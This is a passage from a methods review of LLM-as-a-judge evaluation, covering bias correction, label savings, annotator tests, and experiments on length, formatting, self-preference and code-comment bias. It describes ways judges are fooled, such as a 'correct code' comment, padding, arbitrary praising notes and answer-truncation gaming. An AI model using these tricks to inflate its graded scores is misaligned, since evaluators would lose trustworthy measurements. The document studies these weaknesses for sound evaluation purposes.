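Here $\bar{E}$ and $\bar{J}$ are the expert's and the judge's win rates, and the subscripts give the number of pairs. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives plain PPI, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the two sets of verdicts move together:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(E, J)}{\left(1 + \frac{n}{N}\right)\text{Var}(J)}$$

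with $n$ shared pairs and $N$ further ones. In the example it comes to 0.29, and the result is 51.9% plus or minus 9.4 points, against 9.8 for the experts alone. So the judge does help a little.

Putting the measured $s$ and $t$ into the Rogan-Gladen formula with the same data gives 51% plus or minus about 32 points, which is too wide a range to be useful. The formula divides by $s + t - 1$, here 0.31, so it more than triples every sampling error. It also discards the experts' direct evidence that the candidate won 52 of the 100 shared pairs. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples plain PPI always has a smaller variance than this formula, and that for yes-or-no verdicts PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method of its kind can be.

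The formula is still useful when the labelled pairs are not a random sample of the benchmark, for example when experts labelled a set assembled to contain many bad candidates. Lee and colleagues show that PPI is then biased, whereas the formula still works as long as $s$ and $t$ are the same in the labelled set and the benchmark. For a new benchmark, it seems easier to draw the labelled pairs at random.

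### Reporting the uncertainty

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with accuracies of 90% and 70%, using 1,000 test items and 200 labelled ones. The ordinary 95% interval around the judge's win rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate. An interval that included the uncertainty in $s$ and $t$ contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

They then tried the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. The judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4.1-mini, produced biased raw win rates for all six models tested, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. But the corrected intervals were about 9 to 13 points either way, which is too wide to determine the winner of most close contests.

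Lee and colleagues also compared the corrected judge with the experts' labels alone. Their condition implies that, even with unlimited judged pairs, a judge with equal error rates in both directions must be right about 85% of the time for the Rogan-Gladen correction to beat averaging the labels when the true win rate is 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to beat averaging, though the stronger ones came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark of general instructions.

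*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a checklist for papers that use judges. They should state whether the results are raw or corrected, how many labels the correction used and which systems' outputs those labels covered. They should also report $s$, $t$ and $s + t - 1$ with intervals, and make weaker claims when $s + t - 1$ is small. For a pairwise comparison, most of this fits in a table of four counts like the one above, from which a reader can work out the agreement, both accuracies, the direction of the bias and the corrected win rate.

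Averages may still hide differences between kinds of task. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and offers a version that lets those rates vary between groups of outputs. This version would suit a benchmark that covers five programming languages, although each group would then need its own labels.

### How few labels a judge can save

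In the example the judge saved hardly any expert labels. Dorner and colleagues show that this isn't just bad luck with the numbers. They measure the saving by a factor $\tau$: if $\tau = 2$, then 100 expert labels combined with the judge are as informative as 200 labels without it. However many verdicts the judge produces,

$$\tau \leq \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the expert's verdicts and the judge's. In the example $\rho^2$ is 0.105, so the ceiling is 1.12. An unlimited supply of this judge's verdicts would make 100 expert labels worth at most 112.

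The ceiling rises slowly with accuracy. For a judge with even errors and a candidate level with the reference, $\rho$ is $2a - 1$:

| Judge's accuracy on both sides | Most that 100 expert labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| 70% | 119 |
| 80% | 156 |
| 90% | 278 |

Experts need to label about 384 pairs to measure a win rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points. Using a judge with 80% accuracy could reduce that to 246 pairs at best.

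Dorner and colleagues' best-known result concerns new models that may be better than their judge. If the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the candidate's true score, then $\rho^2$ is at most one half and $\tau$ is at most 2, so the judge can save no more than half the labels. An example with a strong candidate shows why. If the candidate wins on 90% of tasks and the judge agrees with experts on 88%, the judge is wrong on 12% of tasks, while the losses it is used to count occur on only 10%.

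This result doesn't cover the made-up example, because the judge's agreement (66%) is higher than the candidate's true rate (52%). Many close contests will be excluded for the same reason. In such cases the general ceiling applies, and it may be higher or lower than 2.

Both results assume that researchers pick the labelled items uniformly at random, that scores are yes or no, and that the estimate must be unbiased for any judge. The factor-two limit also assumes that judging a task is about as hard as doing it. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that a judge can save more labels where checking is much easier than doing. That may well apply to some faults in code, because noticing that a required function is missing takes less skill than writing it.

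The experimental results mostly stayed below the limit of 2, even where the theorem didn't require it. With GPT-4 as judge on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with expert verdicts, the ceiling was below 2 for all six models, though close to it for some. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it was often far lower. It passed 2 only when leading models judged Llama2-7b, a much weaker model. Replacing the judge's yes-or-no answers with probabilities raised the ceiling somewhat, but not above 2 for a candidate stronger than the judge.

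High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge saves expert labels either. Suppose a candidate is better on 90% of tasks, and a judge picks it on a random 90% of tasks without reading anything. The judge agrees with the experts 82% of the time and its win rate is exactly right, but its verdicts carry no information about which tasks the candidate won, so $\rho$ is zero and the judge saves no labels. A researcher would still have to collect the labels to learn that the win rate was right.

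### Testing whether a judge may replace annotators

Researchers who don't have the resources to correct the results of every benchmark may prefer to check once whether the judge is as good as a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to do this with at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

The researcher sets one annotator aside and counts how often the judge matches the remaining annotators at least as well as that person does, and how often that person matches them at least as well as the judge does. The judge beats the annotator if its rate is significantly higher than the annotator's rate minus a small allowance for the cost of human work. The researcher repeats this for each annotator, adjusts for the number of tests, and accepts the judge if it beats at least half of the annotators. On nine of the ten datasets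 that Calderon and colleagues examined, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt.

That result is less encouraging than it sounds because it counts the best result from several models and prompts on each dataset. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) gives fuller results, covering 18 models and 20 datasets. Its test doesn't need the same people to label every item, so it is practical when many experts each label a few programs. The test repeatedly draws a panel of at least three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures agreement within the panel before and after the swap. The judge passes if the swap raises disagreement by no more than about 10%, after allowing for sampling error.

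With a standard prompt, judges passed the test in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations (35%). With the best of five prompting methods for each judge, they passed in 95 (47%). Results depended mainly on the dataset, so a judge's pass on chatbot answers is weak evidence that it would pass on code. About 100 items were often enough to run the test, so most papers could include it. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when the human annotators barely agree with each other, because the judge then has little shared opinion to match.

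A judge can pass either test and still produce a biased win rate, because both tests measure how well the judge agrees with people and not which side its disagreements favour. Suppose experts agree with one another on only 66% of pairs, and their disagreements favour neither side. The judge in the example above also agrees with the expert on 66% of pairs, so it could plausibly pass as a typical annotator, yet it would still inflate the candidate's win rate by 14 points. The four counts are therefore more useful than a pass for supporting a claim that a system beats its references.

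### Why the accuracies go out of date

The correction would be cheaper if researchers could measure $s$ and $t$ once and reuse them for every later system, but that works only if the judge makes the same errors on every system's outputs. INDICT's results give reason to doubt that it does. Suppose $s$ and $t$ were the same for every system, and the revised code only tied with the references despite its 65.8% win rate. Then the 42.5% win rate of CommandR's unrevised code would mean that it beat the references on at most 16% of tasks, which is possible but seems low. Either INDICT's lead was at least partly real, or the judge was more lenient towards the revised code.

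A small change in leniency can make the corrected win rate badly wrong. For example, the 81/50 judge's $t$ might fall from 50% to 40% on a new candidate that loses more narrowly than the old one, with subtler bugs. If the new candidate is truly better on 51% of tasks, its observed win rate rises to 70.7%, and correcting with the old accuracies gives 67%. The drop in $t$ adds 5 points to the observed win rate, and dividing by 0.31 increases that error to 16 points.

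In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) found errors of this kind in judgments of real coding agents. The study used 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of GitHub issues that uses software tests to decide whether a patch works. Three recent models judged the patches for 250 issues, seeing only the issue and the patch. The more capable the agent, the more often the judges accepted its failed patches, even when Li compared agents on the same issues. A follow-up with eight configurations of a different agent program showed the same pattern.

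Li then compared 20 pairs of older and newer versions. The judges' uncorrected estimates of the difference between the two versions were off by an average of 3.8 points. Correcting them with error rates from the older version raised the average error to 19.5 points. Part of that increase is sampling noise, which the division also magnifies. The judges rated one patch at a time, but the arithmetic is the same for pairwise verdicts.

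It is not clear why judges accept stronger agents' failures more often. Those failures may look more like successes, but when Li tried to predict false acceptance from how many other agents had solved a task, the results were opposite in different domains. Tests also reject some good patches. If stronger agents write more of those, some of the "false" acceptances were correct.

Comparisons between models have the same weakness. Fiedler compared two small open models on biology questions where Google's Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points ahead. One judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of judge accuracies put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's $s + t - 1$ was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other, so no single set could fit both. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead,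 but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones. Some of this would happen even if $s$ and $t$ were fixed, because a weak model gives the judge more chances to accept a wrong answer and fewer to reject a right one. But the paper finds that a judge accepts wrong answers when it would have made the same mistake, and how often this happens depends on the model as well as the judge. It recommends measuring the errors separately for each judge-model pair.

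Rechecking the judge on an old set of labelled outputs won't detect the problem. Li points out that those outputs never change, so the check can reveal a change in the judge but not in the outputs it has to assess. Fresh labels on the new system's outputs are the only safe basis for a correction. Once researchers have them, the judge adds little. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's scores to the labels narrowed Li's intervals for the difference between versions by only 5%, because two versions of an agent tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which leaves the judge few differences to detect.

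### When every system beats the reference

Benchmark references stay fixed while models improve, so strong systems all beat them easily and become hard to tell apart. If one system is better than the reference on 95% of tasks and another on 99%, researchers with a perfect judge would need about 280 tasks per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the 81/50 judge, the measured win rates would be 79.5% and 80.7%, and researchers would need about 16,000 tasks per system. No candidate could score above 81% with this judge, because it recognises a better answer only 81% of the time.

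Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues measured this effect in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), using 750 prompts and each of 22 models in turn as the fixed opponent for the others. A comparison helps to rank two systems only if they get different verdicts against that opponent. The verdicts differed in 45% of cases when the opponent was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, and in 61% when it was the mid-ranking o3 Mini. Weak opponents also produced fewer differing verdicts, because nearly every model beat them.

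Researchers need 617 informative comparisons to detect that one system wins 55% of them. Getting that many takes about 1,000 prompts with o3 Mini as the opponent and 1,372 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a middling opponent for large rankings and comparing systems directly when there are three or fewer.

Showing that a system beats the references requires comparing its outputs with them, and saturation doesn't undermine that claim. But win rates against the references are less reliable for deciding which of two systems is more helpful. If one system scores 79% and another 81%, a slight difference in how the judge responds to their styles could account for the whole gap. Comparing the two systems' outputs directly would be a better test.

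## Experiments on length, comments and formatting

A candidate usually differs from its reference in both presentation and content, and a win rate combines the effects of both. The best-known attempt to separate them, from 2024, concerned chatbots, but the arguments about it also apply to code.

### Taking length out of a win rate

AlpacaEval compares a chatbot's answers to 805 everyday instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. In 2024 the baseline was GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge. The benchmark randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because its designers had found that people, like LLM judges, favoured long answers. After it became a public leaderboard, it became clear that a model could rank higher by writing longer answers.

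Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both sides wrote answers of the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$\Pr[\text{candidate wins}] = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\sigma}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

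Here $m$ is the candidate and $b$ the opponent, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their answers, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. The tanh function flattens out, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the tenth. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly the judge's verdicts vary with length.

To get the adjusted win rate, they set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

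$$\text{adjusted win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{logistic}\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

In a made-up example without the instruction term, the model term is 0.2 and $\phi$ is 0.8. If the candidate's answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is $0.8 \times \tanh(1) = 0.61$, and the candidate wins with probability logistic(0.2 + 0.61), or 69%. Without the length term, the probability is logistic(0.2), or 55%.

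Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by asking models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible.

| | Concise: raw | Concise: adjusted | Standard: raw | Standard: adjusted | Detailed: raw | Detailed: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

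GPT-4 Turbo beat its own ordinary answers 64% of the time when one sentence was added to its prompt. The adjustment reduced that win rate to 52%. An 8-point gap remained between the concise and standard answers, which could be due to remaining bias or a real loss of content.

They then compared both scores with the human votes on Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with the Arena rose from 0.94 for the raw win rate to 0.98 for the adjusted one, though the p-value for the difference was 0.07, so chance isn't quite ruled out. But a rank correlation only measures agreement on the order of the models. A system beats its references only if its win rate is really above 50%, and a score can get that wrong even when it ranks the models perfectly.

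The regression has another weakness that matters for code. It learns the effect of length from differences across instructions in how much longer the candidate's answer is than the opponent's. If the candidate is longer by a similar margin every time, the length term hardly varies and the regression can't distinguish it from the model term. Dubois and colleagues also penalise large values of $\phi$, so the regression would probably attribute most of the advantage to the model rather than to length. This could happen when a system that adds a description and input checks to every function is compared with terse references.

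The penalty was added to stop people from gaming the score by cutting a model's answers down to a few characters except where they were much better than the opponent's. The regression would then attribute the losses to length. This trick raised a score from 3.7% to 25.9% without the penalty and to 12.2% with it.

### Matching the opponent's length

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) controls for length by changing the reference answers rather than how the score is calculated. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five sets of reference answers, with answers under 200 words in the shortest set and between 800 and 1,000 words in the longest. The paper's benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares each of the candidate's answers with a reference answer in the same length range.

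Behind this is a theory of what judges reward. Hu and colleagues assume that the quality of an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ has two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

*Desirability*, $D$, is the probability that the judge would accept the answer. It depends on things like correctness, consistency and tone, but not on length. *Information mass*, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer, measured by its conditional entropy. It grows with length.

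The experiments support the idea that both parts matter, but not that they simply add up. They also show that the judge wasn't just rewarding length. Hu and colleagues pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information, and the result won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Long answers full of unrelated detail also lost. Answers with more relevant detail won more often, and concise ones won less often.

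Win rate rose with answer length over most of the range. GPT-4 Turbo's length-restricted answers were compared with its ordinary ones, which averaged 364 words. Answers of about 146 words won 21% of comparisons, answers of 541 words won 63%, and answers of 708 words won 71%. At 913 words, the win rate fell to 67%.

Length matching can show how much of a gain is due to longer answers. Hu and colleagues applied it to Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after direct preference optimisation, which made their answers longer. For the largest model, the training raised the raw win rate by 8.3 points and the length-matched win rate by 7.0, so most of the gain was not due to length.

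A researcher who replaces a benchmark's terse reference with a longer one is no longer testing whether the system beats the original reference.

### When the longer answer is better

In the averaging example, the candidate is longer partly because it handles an empty list. If users want empty lists handled, a length correction penalises the candidate for the extra code that does this.

Hu and colleagues' human study suggests that this is a real problem. They recruited 25 people who worked in the technology industry or research and knew about language models, and five of them voted on each pair. The table shows win rates for three versions of GPT-4's answers against the standard AlpacaEval opponent.

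| GPT-4's instructions | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

The raw win rates are within about 5 points of the human ones, while the length-controlled rates are off by 7 to 24 points. Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B, and the raw rate was closer to people's votes in all nine cases. Between the first and last rows, the human win rate rises by 56 points and the judge's by 54. On these tasks, GPT-4 favored longer answers about as strongly as people did, so the length correction removed something that people also valued.

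People preferred GPT-4's most elaborate answers to the references 67% of the time, and 59% of the time when the references were matched for length. Length therefore explains only part of the answers' lead.

Dubois and colleagues found that the adjusted score tracked people's judgments better. I don't think their result or this one is wrong, even though they seem to conflict, because they concern different questions.

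Dubois and colleagues compared rankings of different models, whereas Hu and colleagues varied the instructions to one model and asked people about the actual pairs of answers. People who vote on a long answer and a short one are not estimating how they would vote if the answers were equally long.

If a paper claims that users prefer its system's output to the reference, the raw win rate is the relevant figure, provided that people's votes confirm it. If it claims that the system solves the task better than the reference's author did, the comparison at equal length is more informative. Publishing both figures, along with the average lengths, takes almost no extra work.

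People's votes can be questioned too. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 chose an answer of several hundred words on whether a tweet was offensive, while people chose a much shorter one. Programmers who have to maintain the code may also be less patient with extra text than people reading answers to general questions.

### Padded, cut and reformatted answers

A more direct test is to edit an answer so that the right verdict is clear in advance. *Judging the Judges* did this in spring 2025 with five judges. In 50 pairs, one answer expanded the other to nearly three times its length on average without adding facts, so an unbiased judge would declare a tie. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of the text.

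The padding score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The next column converts this into the longer answers' win rate, counting each tie as half a win.

| Judge | Padding score | Win rate of the longer answers | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 72% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 70% | 100% |
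| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 62% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 48% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 44% | 100% |

So the same padded answers would appear to beat their originals by a wide margin with one judge and lose to them with another. INDICT's best win rate against the references was 65.8%, and two of these judges preferred padded answers to their originals more often than that. The padded answers were mostly prose, so this doesn't show that padding explains INDICT's result. All five judges nearly always recognised a complete answer, so an inability to assess content doesn't explain why three of them favoured padding.

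With 50 pairs, chance can move a padding score by up to about 0.28 either way. Llama's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores are clearly above zero, but Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers could be due to chance. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expansion" came out shorter than the original, so the study scored whichever answer was actually longer.

Whether a judge favors or penalizes length also depends on its prompt. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, and the researcher ran each comparison in both orders, Claude's padding score went from −0.12 to +0.14 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.28. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model's length bias measured with one prompt holds for another.

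The effect of formatting was larger. The study presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, markup for headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same scale, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. On the ten coding questions, Claude's preference for markdown was +0.90, while GPT-4o slightly preferred prose.

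Markdown may simply be easier to read, so two people chose between the versions in 30 pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose markdown 53% of the time. The other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, which is 17 to 40 points more often than the human readers did. But one of the two readers was the study's author, and the readers agreed on only 53% of pairs. The 17-point gap could be chance because there were so few verdicts, but the 40-point gap is far too large for that.

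Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the markdown preference from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same instruction raised GPT-4o's padding score from −0.04 to +0.26, so an instruction that reduces one bias may increase another.

### Changing how code looks but not what it does

Programs suit these experiments because a researcher can change how a program looks without changing what it does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go). Each problem had one working and one failing program, both written by people. The team removed the comments and asked six LLM judges whether each program was correct. They then made six changes, one at a time, and asked again.

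The table shows GPT-4o's results as ranges across four of the languages. Without any change, the model accepted 84% to 90% of the working programs and 37% to 43% of the failing ones.

| Change to the program | Working programs accepted (points) | Failing programs accepted (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A comment reading "correct code" | +5 to +8 | +9 to +12 |
| A comment implying that an expert wrote it | 0 to +4 | +1 to +4 |
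| Random 24-letter variable names | −2 to +3 | +2 to +8 |
| A comment implying that a beginner wrote it | −4 to −6 | −4 to −8 |
| Comments describing a different task | −22 to −27 | −15 to −19 |
| One function that the program never uses | −3 to −7 | −4 to +5 |

Adding a two-word comment raised the share of failing programs that GPT-4o accepted by about 10 percentage points. Other judges were easier to influence. Llama 3.1 70B accepted 49% of the working Python programs without the comment and 83% with it.

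The programming language made little difference. Averaged over judges and changes, accuracy shifted by 7.4 points in C++, 7.7 in Go and 8.0 in Python.

Adding one unused function to a program had no consistent effect on the judge, but adding several did. Moon and colleagues added up to eight unused functions to Python programs, which made the programs about five to six times as long, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge them. It accepted 89% of working programs, up from 80%, and 53% of failing ones, up from 37%. This is the closest test here of length bias in code, because the added functions did nothing.

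Replacing the programmers' original variable names with random ones made Gemini more lenient, even when the random names had only two letters, and it became more lenient as the names grew longer. These results are odder than the previous ones because a human reader would probably find a program full of random 24-letter names harder to check.

When Moon and colleagues had Gemini think of test cases before judging the Python programs, misleading comments reduced its acceptance of working programs by 3 points instead of 11. The "correct code" comment still raised that acceptance by 8 points, and its effect on failing programs fell only from 12 points to 7. Writing test cases therefore helped much more against comments that misdescribed the program than against those that praised it. However, average accuracy on the unaltered programs dropped from 72% to 67%.

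These judges assessed one program at a time, so the shifts don't translate directly into win rates. In a pairwise comparison, a comment that both programs contain might have little effect. The risk is greatest when only the candidate has the comments and extra functions, because every shift then favours the same side.

### Notes about the code

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested pairwise judging without changing the programs. It used the pairs from *CodeJudgeBench*, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and added to the prompt a short note describing the two outputs. A typical note described the first output as a refined revision and the second as the original draft. The notes were arbitrary, so a judge that relied on the code would ignore them.

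The study reports results for both orders of the correct and incorrect programs for its two small open models, which are both from Alibaba's Qwen family. Averaging the two orders shows how often each judge chose the first output on code-writing tasks, which would be 50% without position bias.

| Note on the first output | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 58% | 46% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 92% | 55% |
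| Refined revision | 85% | 56% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 77% | 50% |
| Gives step-by-step reasoning | 71% | 52% |
| 90% of developers preferred this style | 56% | 43% |
| Extended, highly detailed response | 29% | 39% |

Qwen2.5-Coder, the model trained specifically on code, almost always chose whichever program the note called confident. When the correct program came second, the model's accuracy fell from 44% to 8%. Its verdicts also became more consistent, because it was following the note instead of the code. It repeated its own verdict 86% of the time with this note, compared with 59% without one.

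Describing an output as long made both judges less favorable to it, but in Moon and colleagues' experiment, making a program longer made Gemini more lenient. How a judge responds to the word "detailed" is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond when an output contains more detail.

Zhao and colleagues report similar effects for a GPT model, which they tested only with the correct program first. A "refined" note raised its accuracy on code-writing tasks from 80% to 89%, and a "detailed" note lowered it to 70%. These figures need an explanation before anyone relies on them, because the GPT model's overall accuracy on these tasks is exactly 12.48 points higher than Qwen3-4B's with each of the eleven notes and with no note. The gap is likewise constant at 8.50 points on code repair and 19.03 on test writing. Two separately measured judges would not differ by a constant to two decimal places.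 The study is therefore good evidence about two small models, but it does not show how far stronger judges would follow the notes.

### What extracting the code removes and leaves

Le and colleagues gave INDICT's judge only the code, without markdown, introductions or explanations, or any sentences in them that call the answer refined or robust. This precaution seems worthwhile given the markdown results.

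But all six of Moon and colleagues' changes were inside the program, so extraction doesn't remove them. In the averaging example, a simple script could delete the candidate's description and comments, leaving six lines to the reference's two. It couldn't safely delete the input checks, because they change what the program does. It could delete unused helper functions, but not those that do part of the program's work.

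Deleting comments also has drawbacks. Some users want good comments, and Jiang and colleagues found that judges were better at picking the correct program when they saw the full response, including comments. A researcher could run the comparison both with and without comments. If the candidate leads only when comments are included, its claimed advantage is in its documentation, and programmers can assess whether that documentation is good.

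Before evaluating any system, a researcher could also test the judge on the benchmark's own references by adding neutral comments and an unused function to each one and having the judge compare the result with the original. If the decorated references won 60% of the time, a candidate's 60% win rate against the original references would be weak evidence that its outputs were better in anything more than decoration. Programmers would need to look at a sample of the pairs, in case the added comments do help.

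### Why terse references are exposed

Randomising the order doesn't cancel a judge's taste for elaboration if the candidates are consistently elaborate and the references consistently terse.

Model outputs are likely to differ in length from reference solutions. A reference often exists to show a correct solution or to supply half of a training pair, and its author may have had no reason to explain it. Models tend to write more. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites a finding that code from AI agents was 2.3 times as verbose as code in 473 open-source Python projects. However, another study in the review found that models wrote shorter but more complicated programs than the benchmarks' own solutions. Researchers should therefore measure the difference in length rather than assume it.

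Models' tendency to write long answers and judges' preference for them may also have a common origin. Hu and colleagues looked at 14 preference datasets used to train chatbots and found that the preferred answers were generally longer. They also tested ten reward models, which developers train on such data to score a chatbot's answers during training. All ten gave detailed answers higher average scores than concise ones. Unlike the person who wrote a two-line reference, a model trained this way would be pushed to write longer answers, and it could plausibly come to prefer them when it acts as a judge.

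### Where newer judges do better

Newer judges are much better at ignoring the order of answers, at least in easy cases. *Judging the Judges* tested five models on pairs of identical answers, and none favoured either position by more than 0.04 on the paper's scale. GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the first answer in an earlier test by Zheng and colleagues, but that test used harder pairs. Small models such as Qwen2.5-Coder-3B still favour one position.

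Judges have made less progress in resisting padding. In 2023, GPT-4 already resisted most of the padded lists that fooled GPT-3.5. Two years later, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference for padded answers under a plain prompt, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The two studies used different kinds of padding, so their results aren't directly comparable, but newer models evidently aren't guaranteed to resist it.

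Larger judges are not necessarily more robust. In Moon and colleagues' experiments, misleading comments shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of 21 points and the smaller GPT-4o mini's by 16. The larger Llama model was also more easily misled than the smaller one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the more recent models in that study, was slightly more robust than the rest. But on formatting, GPT-4o was the closest to the human readers in *Judging the Judges*, although it was the oldest of the five models tested.

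Kadam's experiments give some reason for optimism. Prompts that asked four models for higher-quality code barely changed judges' scores. When a program repeatedly made the models fix warnings from an automatic code checker, a judge rated the resulting code lower for every model, so extra revision evidently doesn't raise every judge's scores, even when it satisfies the checker.

Most of the named judges in these bias experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores shouldn't be applied to the leading models of late 2026. A team that uses one of these newer models as its judge can repeat the padding test with its own prompt and references. Fifty pairs would be enough to reveal a bias as large as Llama's, but detecting a 10-point bias in the win rate would take a few hundred.

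## Experiments on judges' preference for machine-written output

A language model writes the candidate, while the reference may come from a person or a different model. Stripping comments and matching lengths doesn't change this. If a judge favours one kind of author, that preference biases every verdict in the same direction.

### Three reasons for the same verdict

When a judge picks the candidate, the candidate may simply be better. But the judge may also favour its own model family (self-preference) or anything written by a language model (machine-text preference). If the three effects add up on the log-odds scale, the win rate $w$ is

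$$\log\frac{w}{1-w} = \delta + \phi + \mu$$

where $\delta$ is the candidate's advantage in quality, $\phi$ is a bonus for the judge's own family and $\mu$ is a bonus for machine text. INDICT's best win rate, 65.8%, corresponds to a total of 0.65. That total fits a better candidate and an unbiased judge. It fits equally well a candidate no better than the reference and a judge that likes machine text. More tasks can't settle the matter, because each one adds the same terms. Researchers have to change the judge or the opponent.

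| The judge compares | Terms in the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Its own family's output with a human reference | $\delta + \phi + \mu$ |
| Another family's output with a human reference | $\delta + \mu$ |
| Its own family's output with another family's | $\delta + \phi$ |
| Outputs from two other families | $\delta$ |

Quality differs from row to row, so researchers also need an independent measure of $\delta$. Most experiments on self-preference use the third row, where both outputs come from models and any bonus for machine text cancels out.

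### Subtracting a neutral panel's verdicts

One independent measure is a panel of other judges. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had pairs of models answer the same instructions and had each model judge the pair. They took the majority verdict of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the "gold" judgment. Their *DBG score* is the win rate a judge gives itself minus the win rate the panel gives it:

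$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x[\sigma(\delta + b)] - \mathbb{E}_x[\sigma(\delta)]$$

Here $\sigma$ converts log-odds to a probability, $b$ is the judge's bonus for its own answer, and the average runs over instructions $x$.

Subtracting the panel's win rate from the judge's can change which judge appears to favour its own answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a 52.3% win rate over Llama 3.1 70B's, but the panel gave them 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score was −2.2 points. Llama split the same comparisons evenly, but the panel gave Llama's answers a win rate of only 45.5%, so Llama's score was +4.5 points.

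Small judges had much higher DBG scores than large ones. Against Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. This doesn't necessarily mean that small models prefer their own answers. A judge that chose at random between its own poor answers and far better ones would pick its own 50% of the time, and its DBG score would be close to 50.

Scores near zero are also uncertain. Each dataset had 500 tasks, and if a judge and the panel disagree on a fifth of them, sampling error is about 4 points either way.

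Chen, Wang and colleagues compared the panel with human annotators on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The panel gave the larger model a 66% win rate and the annotators gave it 63%, although they agreed on only 74 of the pairs. So the panel's errors mostly cancelled out in this comparison. They might not cancel out when a model's answer is compared with a human-written reference. If all three panel members prefer machine-written text, that preference is present in both of the scores that are subtracted to calculate DBG, so it cancels out. A DBG score of zero would then rule out a preference for the judge's own model family, but not a preference for machine-written text in general.

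### Using tests to decide who was right

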